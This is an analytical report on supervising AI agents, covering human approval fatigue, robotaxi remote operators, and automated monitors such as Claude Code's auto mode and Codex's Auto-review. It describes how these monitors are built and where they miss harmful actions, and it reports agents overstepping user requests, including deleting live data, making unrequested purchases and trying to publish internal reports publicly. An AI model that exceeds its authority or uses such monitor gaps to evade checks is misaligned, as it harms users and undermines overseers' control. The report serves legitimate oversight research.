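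The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped only six that it had allowed. By these figures, both missed 110 commands, and adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

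There were enough testers that chance is unlikely to have affected the rate much, but the setting was artificial. The testers were not working on their own project and had no files, money or customers to lose. A developer in charge of a live system might check each command more carefully. But a developer who has used the same tool for months without trouble might pay less attention than a tester who knows about the evaluation. The rate in ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

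Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in the article announcing it as the new default. The article reports how many dangerous commands the classifier and the human testers each stopped, but not how many safe ones they stopped. A classifier that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means less without a false-alarm rate. The missing rate does not make the human result any better, because the testers were free to refuse commands and rarely did.

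Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. But a model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

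There is good evidence that approving routine commands one by one protects people less than Anthropic's classifier does. This evidence applies much less to an engineer examining one important change, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Why attention fades

Research on people who supervise machines long predates AI agents. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and erodes their skill at it. Later studies found that people monitor a system less closely when it is reliable. Approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as they answer more approval prompts, fits this pattern.

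Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls them errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not point out. Someone who reviews an agent's work can make both, by approving a harmful command because the agent proposed it or by overlooking a fault in a file that the agent described as finished. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed such errors to how people divide their attention. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more careful will have a limited effect while they still receive the same number of prompts.

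*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied 36 people as they completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their pulse changed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

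A company therefore cannot confirm that a review was good by checking that someone opened the file and ran a test. The result also suggests that as agents improve and fail visibly less often, reviewers will get fewer reminders to check carefully. In interviews the team held before the experiment, one person said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking.

Yan's experiment tested people without a software background, who may soon make up much of the market for agents. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. In a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the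 participant. It referred all seven cases of overreach, but participants still approved 46% of them, so detecting more overreach did not by itself improve their decisions.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

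People in Yan's study did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their tasks were very different. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts in plain language, and more than a third of the day's actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine ones. Unrequested actions are also a milder category than dangerous ones. Nearly everyone who had to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call many users would welcome. Excluding that call, this group would have blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions. The comparison suggests that clear wording and fewer prompts help, but it cannot show how much each contributes.

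### Commands, plans and interruptions

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts, up from about 93% in an earlier count. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because attentive users would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were safe. It is more persuasive alongside the experiment, in which people approved most of the clearly unsafe commands.

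The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which shows that they read plans and are willing to say no. A plan describes an aim in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas they often have to work out what a command would do. The 39% is not a detection rate either, since people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design.

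In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the agent's action. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, does not show what the code in that file will do.

Reviewing an agent's plan is therefore a better way to check whether it has understood the job, but a poor way to catch a mistake about which machine or folder a command will affect. Alexey Grigorev, for instance, would presumably have approved a plan to remove his duplicate servers. An agent can also depart from its plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep their limits in place when that happens.

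In a sensible arrangement, a person would approve the plan, leave routine steps to the sandbox and automated checks, and return for steps that are hard to reverse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly proposes a preview of the plan, confirmation of irreversible or unusual steps, and a way to interrupt at any time. It also calls for explicit rules for payments, deletions, password handling and outside messages, though not the same rule for each.

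For the few steps that still need approval, reviewers could make their own decision before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that people who do this rely less on an AI's recommendation. For example, an engineer could write down which servers a deletion should affect, then compare that list with the agent's. This takes time, so it would be hard to sustain for dozens of commands a day, but it is reasonable for one deletion a week.

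Experienced users have moved away from approving every step, but they interrupt the agent more often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that in Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. According to Anthropic's account of the data, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user.

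Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though some of the extra interruptions may reflect harder tasks or the greater number of chances an unattended agent has to make mistakes. The change is probably an improvement for reversible work, but users now watch actions live instead of approving them beforehand, so the first bad action may take effect before they react. Anthropic warns that the approach requires users skilled and attentive enough to notice when the agent drifts, and that it is likely to work less well for people running several agents at once.

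Keeping people involved can improve an agent's work as well as catch dangerous commands. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three earlier systems in which agents working with people performed better than fully autonomous ones. People can supply preferences, missing facts and corrections to the goal, but a yes-or-no prompt about a shell command gives them little opportunity to do so.

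### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies have for several years employed people to support autonomous systems in public, and they have largely stopped supervising these systems continuously. In *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong describes how safety operators at the Chinese company Pony.ai moved from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat and then to the back. Eventually the operators left the cars, and some moved to an office, where they now answer requests from vehicles and passengers.

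Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it requests advice from them, which it can accept or reject. The fleet was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, so staff time averaged less than two minutes per ride. By the end of November the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, so the February ratio may no longer hold.

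The ratio also doesn't show how often the cars need help. A company whose cars rarely request it could publish the same ratio as one with overworked staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven American companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

On-call help works only if the car detects that it has a problem, and a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no reason to request help. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Waymo took its cars off freeways until it is confident they can handle closed lanes. It limited where the system could go instead of relying on people to catch each mistake, much as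 a company might remove an agent's access to a live database.

The person who answers an AI agent's request for help can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, although Waymo had told Senator Markey that its cars can reject advice.

The arrangement came under the most strain on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the resulting delays added to congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that the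 surge also slowed answers on the hotline for police and firefighters. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Agents in a company's offices can fail together if they all depend on the same model, cloud service or supplier's website. An outage could make many of them ask for help within the same few minutes.

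### The cost of keeping someone at the screen

Staffing one monitoring position around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If each employee works 36 hours a week and is never absent, a company needs 168 ÷ 36, or about 4.7, employees. If each is away for six weeks of the year, it needs about 5.3.

Pay depends heavily on the country and the skill required, so the figures below assume a round $50 an hour for wages, taxes and overheads. At that rate, one seat staffed 24 hours a day costs $8,400 a week, or about $437,000 a year. The figures also assume that the agents work around the clock and that each makes 120 tool calls an hour.

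| Agents per person | Cost per agent per hour | Cost per agent per week | Attention per agent each hour | Attention per tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $8,400 | 60 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 10 | $5 | $840 | 6 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 100 | $0.50 | $84 | 36 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

Watching one agent continuously costs as much as staffing a job around the clock. A company might accept this for a short trial, or for an agent that does the work of several people, but the cost would cancel the savings in most ordinary uses. A reviewer would still not stay attentive the whole time. If every call needed approval, the reviewer would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes, and Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Shorter shifts might help but would require more staff.

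The cost of a human monitor is easier to justify when one person watches ten agents, but that leaves three seconds per command, too little time to understand most of them. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each plain-language request when every action needed their approval, and they still let 40% of the overreach through. At that pace, a person could answer about 450 requests an hour, enough for fewer than four of these agents. One person can watch ten only if most of the agents' actions need no approval.

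One person monitoring 100 agents faces 12,000 tool calls an hour. If they spent 30 seconds on each call they examined, they would see only 1% of the calls and would usually miss a single harmful one. At this ratio, the person is in effect reviewing a sample or waiting for alerts.

Waymo can operate 43 vehicles per person because its staff wait for requests. The ratio also makes the workforce look smaller than it is, since it counts only the people on duty. Keeping 70 seats filled around the clock would take about 327 employees working 36 hours a week, or roughly one for every nine vehicles. This may partly explain why Goldman Sachs, as Wong reports, puts the current ratio at six vehicles per remote worker. Goldman expects it to reach 26 by 2035. New staff also need time to become useful. Pony.ai trains its recruits for about a month, then has them work under an experienced colleague for around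 six months.

On-call monitoring needs few staff when alerts are spread out, but those staff can fall far behind when many alerts arrive at once. Suppose each of 100 agents raises an alert once every 40 hours and each alert takes ten minutes to resolve. One person would then spend about 25 minutes of every hour on alerts, which leaves time to investigate properly. If an outage caused all 100 agents to raise an alert at once, the same person would have almost 17 hours of work waiting.

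A company can pay for spare staff who are idle most of the time, or it can have its agents stop safely while they wait for a person. Driverless cars often pull over when they cannot reach a remote worker in time. An office agent that has only drafted an email can wait for hours without harm, but one that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave orders split between two systems. The company would need to decide in advance where such a job can safely pause, and have a person ready before the agent continues past that point.

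## Automated monitors with people on call

One person can be on call for 100 agents only if something else checks the agents' 12,000 tool calls an hour. Automated monitors increasingly do this. A monitor is a model or classifier that checks an agent's actions and can block them or alert a person. According to METR (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments were already using AI models as monitors in January 2026.

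Commercial coding agents use monitors to decide whether an action can run. OpenAI's monitor for research work instead follows the agent's activity and alerts a person to problems, so some of that activity may take effect before the person finds out.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode's classifier judges only some of Claude's actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude can read and search files without a check because those tools change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without one, since the user can review the edits through version control. Narrow permission rules the user wrote earlier still apply, but auto mode sets aside broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script. The classifier judges most of what remains, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

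For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. The harness removes Claude's messages so that Claude's justifications cannot sway the decision. It also removes the tools' output, because that is where an attacker's planted instructions would arrive. A separate filter scans that output before Claude reads it and adds a warning if it looks like a prompt injection.

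The classifier does not see Claude's messages or the tool output, so if Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked the name up or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at judging actions that exceeded the user's request. By August 2026 the company was supplying a few selected facts instead, such as whether a code repository is public.

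The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the model reviews the case again, reasoning in writing, and clears most of the false alarms. The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules for what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs and sending internal data outside.

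The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise deleting branches on the team's shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier blocks a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

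Most of the classifier's blocks do not involve a person. Claude receives a reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if no user is present. Claude can also ask sooner. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user had to choose the next step.

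In October Anthropic announced that a similar check would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Many users of those apps cannot judge a shell command themselves, so they lose less by letting the check decide than a careful developer does.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. It relies more on the sandbox. Codex works without review inside the sandbox. When it asks to do something outside, such as contacting a blocked site or writing to another folder, a second Codex agent reviews the request in the user's place. The second agent also reviews calls to connected services that would otherwise need the user's approval. Requests to control an application on the user's screen still go to the user.

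According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their output, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. OpenAI gives its reviewer much of the material that Anthropic removes. This should help the reviewer distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's account and to text from outsiders. The companies' published results cannot show which choice is better, because their models and test cases also differ.

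Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and had no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer. Under manual approval, each would have interrupted the user.
- The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven.
- After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

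In this snapshot, Auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to three. The ratio depends on the sandbox because a tighter sandbox sends more actions to review.

Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer receives the override and can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users approve actions of that kind. An organisation can therefore use the policy to prevent a tired or hurried employee from approving certain actions.

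Auto-review checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so an agent can ruin files it has permission to edit without triggering a review. In more than half of the confirmed cases of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, the damage stayed within the agent's project. Auto mode has a similar gap for file edits within the project, although it does check shell commands there. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately conceals its aims.

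### OpenAI's staged monitoring

OpenAI's research monitor starts with the model's activations, the large set of numbers a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). A small detector can learn which patterns in these numbers accompany a certain kind of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models pursue a high score without doing the intended task, and detectors that can pick it up efficiently in real time. Such detectors use little enough compute to run constantly, whereas having a second large model examine every token would use a great deal.

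As OpenAI described its system in August 2026, detectors run at every token and pass possible problems to more capable and more expensive automated investigators. These examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) names four layers that come before people are involved: the detectors, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

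OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that the agent did anything wrong. The two periods can add up to an hour, not counting any time before the monitoring flagged the activity.

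OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work. A spokesperson said the figure reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost.

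Within weeks, OpenAI had extended the approach to paying customers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced monitoring for all external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". Anthropic's auto mode uses much less compute, since it adds only a small number of tokens to each tool call. In August, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for those tokens.

The main case for OpenAI's approach is a claim in the company's report on the Hugging Face breach, its worst incident. The report states that OpenAI's current monitor for written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that this monitoring had not failed in July, because it was not running. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but the company built the monitor and already knew the details of the incident. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's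 Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July.

### What the error rates were measured on

A monitor can miss a harmful action or block a harmless one, and both rates depend on the test cases.

| Monitor | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
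| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to send out data | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | Missed 11% |
| Auto mode | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | Missed 12% before changes, 7% after |
| Auto-review | Real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved | Refused 0.9% |
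| Auto-review | Invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Invented prompt injections of three serious kinds | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% figure most closely reflects the mistakes a customer would face, because Claude actually attempted those actions. But it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

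Auto mode's second stage makes it more convenient but somewhat less safe. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Any staged system can lose real cases this way. If each of four successive stages forwarded 95% of the real cases it received, only about 81% would reach a person.

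Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which adjusted the classifier. The share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%, counting both the shared attacks and a set Anthropic never saw. Results on the unseen set are better evidence because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to it. On that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and began missing about 2% of those it had caught. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

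Trębacz and colleagues' low miss rate for prompt injections covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When deletions and tampering are included, Auto-review missed 9.8%, mostly cases it rated as not serious enough to block. The researchers often agreed with those ratings, so part of the difference comes from how they separated harmful actions from harmless ones.

Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded without it, so nearly all of this protection came from the models themselves. Auto-review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, lowering the success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results,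 and the new version may perform differently.

Results from customers' own sessions are harder to interpret. The rates of serious unrequested harm given earlier, 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, apply only to sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged.

That selection could create a difference where none exists. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 63 in each mode. If they also flagged 937 harmless sessions under manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions would be seriously harmful. If they flagged 2,562 harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because long unattended runs look unusual more often, the figure would be 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. The selection could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. Drawing sessions at random from each mode would avoid this problem, but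 serious harm is rare enough that someone would have to grade a very large number of sessions.

### Nine harmful actions among 4,000 alerts

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful. A monitor that detects 89% of harmful actions would catch about nine. If it also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic measured on its staff's tool calls, it raises about 4,000 false alarms:

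- True alerts: 10 × 0.89 ≈ 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 9 ÷ 4,009 ≈ 0.2%, or about one in 450

The ten harmful actions are an assumption, and the two rates come from separate tests of different versions of auto mode, but the general result does not depend on the exact values. The reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, because harmless actions are far more common than harmful ones. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 5,000 false alerts for the same nine true ones, while perfect detection would add only one true alert.

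If a person spent five minutes on each alert, checking them all would take about 334 hours. At the $50 an hour assumed earlier for monitoring staff, that would cost about $16,700, or nearly $1,900 for each harmful action caught. That is a low price if one of the nine actions would have deleted a company's live database, but not if most would have been minor. The reviewer would also see hundreds of false alarms for each real one, which is likely to cause the same inattention as endless approval prompts.

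Auto mode and Auto-review avoid much of this work by sending the refusal to the agent first. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. In OpenAI's snapshot, three in seven denials reached a person. At that rate, about 1,700 of the 4,009 would still reach someone, but each would go to the user who set the task, who could probably judge it faster than a stranger in a monitoring centre.

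Since mid-May, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, have included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial. False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure.

### How much delay is acceptable

OpenAI's half-hour target suits harm that develops slowly. An agent making 120 tool calls an hour would make 60 before the alert and another 60 before the deadline for a pause. This response time would have been soon enough in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI believes it would have had more than a day's warning, and much faster than the three days UK AISI took without a live monitor. But PocketOS lost its database to a single request, so an alarm half an hour later would only have started the recovery sooner.

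Gates can stop a single command, but the agent has to wait for each decision. Both companies reduce the waiting by letting routine work skip the check, and auto mode's quick first pass decides most of the remaining cases. If a gate times out, Codex reports this to the agent separately from a refusal, because a timeout does not show that the action was unsafe.

The wait is probably short compared with manual approval. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than others. But those users chose to adopt it, so they may already have been more productive or had more routine work.

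For a commercial agent, it makes sense to put a gate before actions that are hard to reverse and use slower monitoring for patterns that appear only over many steps. For example, reading one customer's record is normal for a support agent, but reading 5,000 in an hour suggests that something is wrong.

### Who sees the customer's data

To judge an agent's work, a monitor has to process some of what the agent handles, which may include source code, medical notes or private email. The provider's servers already process this text to run the model, so a monitor on the same servers doesn't need to send it to another company. The privacy risk grows when the provider keeps the text longer or shows it to staff.

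Who receives the alerts therefore matters. Auto mode and Auto-review escalate to the user, who normally has access to the data already. OpenAI's research monitor pages OpenAI staff. That is unremarkable for internal experiments, but if a provider handled customers' sessions the same way, its employees would read customers' work. In the example above, they would look at about 4,000 innocent actions to find nine harmful ones. Reducing false alarms protects customers' privacy as well as saving staff time.

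A provider can limit the exposure of customer data by showing reviewers only the flagged step and the few before it, and by deleting the material when the case closes. A customer with very sensitive data might want its own staff to receive the alerts. The provider might then never learn that its model had misbehaved, and the same fault could affect other customers.

Providers also study sessions to improve their products. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has models search real conversations for misbehaviour that its tests did not anticipate, with users' reactions as a clue. Anthropic limited its comparison of flagged sessions to accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. This respects customers' choices, but it can leave out the confidential work where a mistake would do the most damage. Codex keeps transcripts of Auto-review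 sessions on the user's computer by default, so a company can examine them without asking OpenAI. The model still processes the text on OpenAI's servers.

### Whether a monitor shares the agent's blind spots

Monitors are often closely related to the agents they check. Auto mode's classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described the feature, and Auto-review's reviewer is a Codex agent. If similar training has led both models to treat a certain risky command as normal, the monitor is likely to approve it when the agent proposes it.

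Auto mode's results are consistent with this worry. It missed 17% of Claude's real mistakes but only 5.7% of invented attempts to send out data. However, the real cases may have been harder, since many depended on exactly what the user had agreed to, and 52 cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. The 17% already includes the effect of any blind spots the models share, because it counts only actions that Claude had tried to take.

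OpenAI replies that the reviewer has a different job. The main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat a restriction as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only decides whether a single action should run. Anthropic also gives the two models different information by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier. Both arguments are reasonable for mistakes caused by eagerness or misleading reasoning, but they are weaker when neither model has a crucial piece of information, such as that a server labelled "test" is running a live shop.

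A monitor from another provider might miss different problems, but the customer's data would then go to a second company. People do not fully solve the problem either, since Anthropic's testers stopped very few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

Another approach is to monitor both the agent's actions and its written reasoning. Checking actions can stop a harmful command even if the reasoning looks innocent, and reading the reasoning can reveal a harmful plan while each action still looks harmless. But written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, although this finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often overall. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports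 similar concerns from outside experts about the model's design.

Detectors that read a model's activations do not depend on what it writes, so they are worth using alongside the other checks. There is still little evidence of how well they work on long, complicated tasks. Henry found no sign that anyone had examined the model's internal activity during the Hugging Face incident or the investigations that followed. Henry also quotes a December 2025 assessment by Google DeepMind researchers that most existing techniques for examining internal activity work poorly on large models acting as agents.

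## Who applies the measures and who loosens them

When OpenAI runs an agent on its research cluster, one company trains the model, operates the sandbox, issues the credentials and reads the logs. A customer's agent usually depends on several parties: the provider, perhaps a separate cloud host, the deployer and the person giving the instructions. Any of them may be able to loosen a limit, and each may assume that another is monitoring the agent.

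Tests can also involve more than one party. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that UK AISI was responsible for its July incident because it ran the operation, even though outside companies had built the models. By that reasoning, a business is responsible for what its agent does to strangers. But many businesses use sandboxes they cannot inspect, unlike AISI, which had set up its own machines and network.

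### Three ways to divide the controls

The table compares Claude Cowork on Anthropic's servers, Codex on company-managed computers, and an agent that a company builds on Anthropic's API and runs in its own sandbox.

| Control | Hosted product (Cowork) | Desktop product (Codex) | Built on the interface, own sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Anthropic runs it | The employee's computer runs it, in a mode the administrator permits | The company builds and maintains it |
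| Network rules | The administrator chooses them and Anthropic's proxy enforces them | The administrator sets them and a proxy enforces them | The company's own firewall |
| Credentials | Anthropic keeps those for connected services outside the sandbox | The computer's password store holds them | The company stores and replaces them |
| Logs | The administrator can export Anthropic's records | The administrator can collect them from Codex | The company keeps its own, and Anthropic also receives tool inputs and outputs |
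| Stop button | The administrator can switch off cloud sessions | The user can interrupt the agent | The company can stop the session or its own machines |

Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The virtual machine on the user's computer remains only for existing desktop deployments. Each cloud session gets a new sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. Login tokens inside the sandbox expire within hours. The agent can still reach files on the user's computer through the desktop app, but only in folders the user has connected and only while the app is online.

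In return, the customer gives up some visibility, because its endpoint security software cannot monitor activity inside the cloud sandbox, just as it could not inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export activity records instead, but those records come from the provider. To check them independently, the customer would have to look for traces in the systems the agent had used.

On a desktop, the employee's own machine enforces the limits, so it matters who can change them. The settings that OpenAI publishes for its own staff permit two sandbox modes, one for reading only and one for editing within a workspace. Employees cannot switch to a mode without a sandbox, but they can approve a request to go outside it, once or for the rest of the session. OpenAI also ties Codex to the company's ChatGPT workspace, which makes Codex activity available in the company's compliance logs. When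 endpoint software flags something unusual, an AI triage agent uses the Codex logs to find out what the employee had asked for, then passes its analysis to the security team. An individual subscriber has no administrator or security team, and can set and remove the limits alone.

A company that builds its own agent takes on the most work. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic runs the model and the loop around it, while a program on the company's machines collects each job, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Security model* lists nine responsibilities that fall to the company, including hardening the sandbox, restricting outbound traffic and limiting what each tool can do. Anthropic does not inspect the sandbox and cannot tell if someone has stolen a key. Revoking the key takes effect at the program's next call to Anthropic,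 so it would not by itself interrupt a command already running, and the company needs its own way to do that.

Renting a sandbox from a cloud host removes some of this work. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, AWS runs each session in its own microVM and patches the kernel. The customer remains responsible for the agent's code, its permissions and its defences against prompt injection. The customer must also track which session belongs to which user, because AWS does not enforce this. A mistake there could show one user another's data even if the microVM worked perfectly. Any code inside the microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's AWS role, so the damage a compromise could do depends on how narrowly the customer has defined that role. AWS warns that the permissions its command-line tool generates for development are too broad for production, but a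 small team that moves a prototype straight into service could easily keep them.

The customer does more of the security work if the agent runs on servers in the customer's own account, according to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*. A buyer therefore can't tell who secures an agent just from knowing that it "runs on AWS".

### Four vendors and their sandboxes

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS offer while a model is in use. The study covered 20 mechanisms, including usage records, output filters, sandboxes and ways to cut off access, and found that 15 had some commercial basis in production. Ansari concluded that only OpenAI sold its own ready-made sandbox, while the other three offered guidance and left customers to build one.

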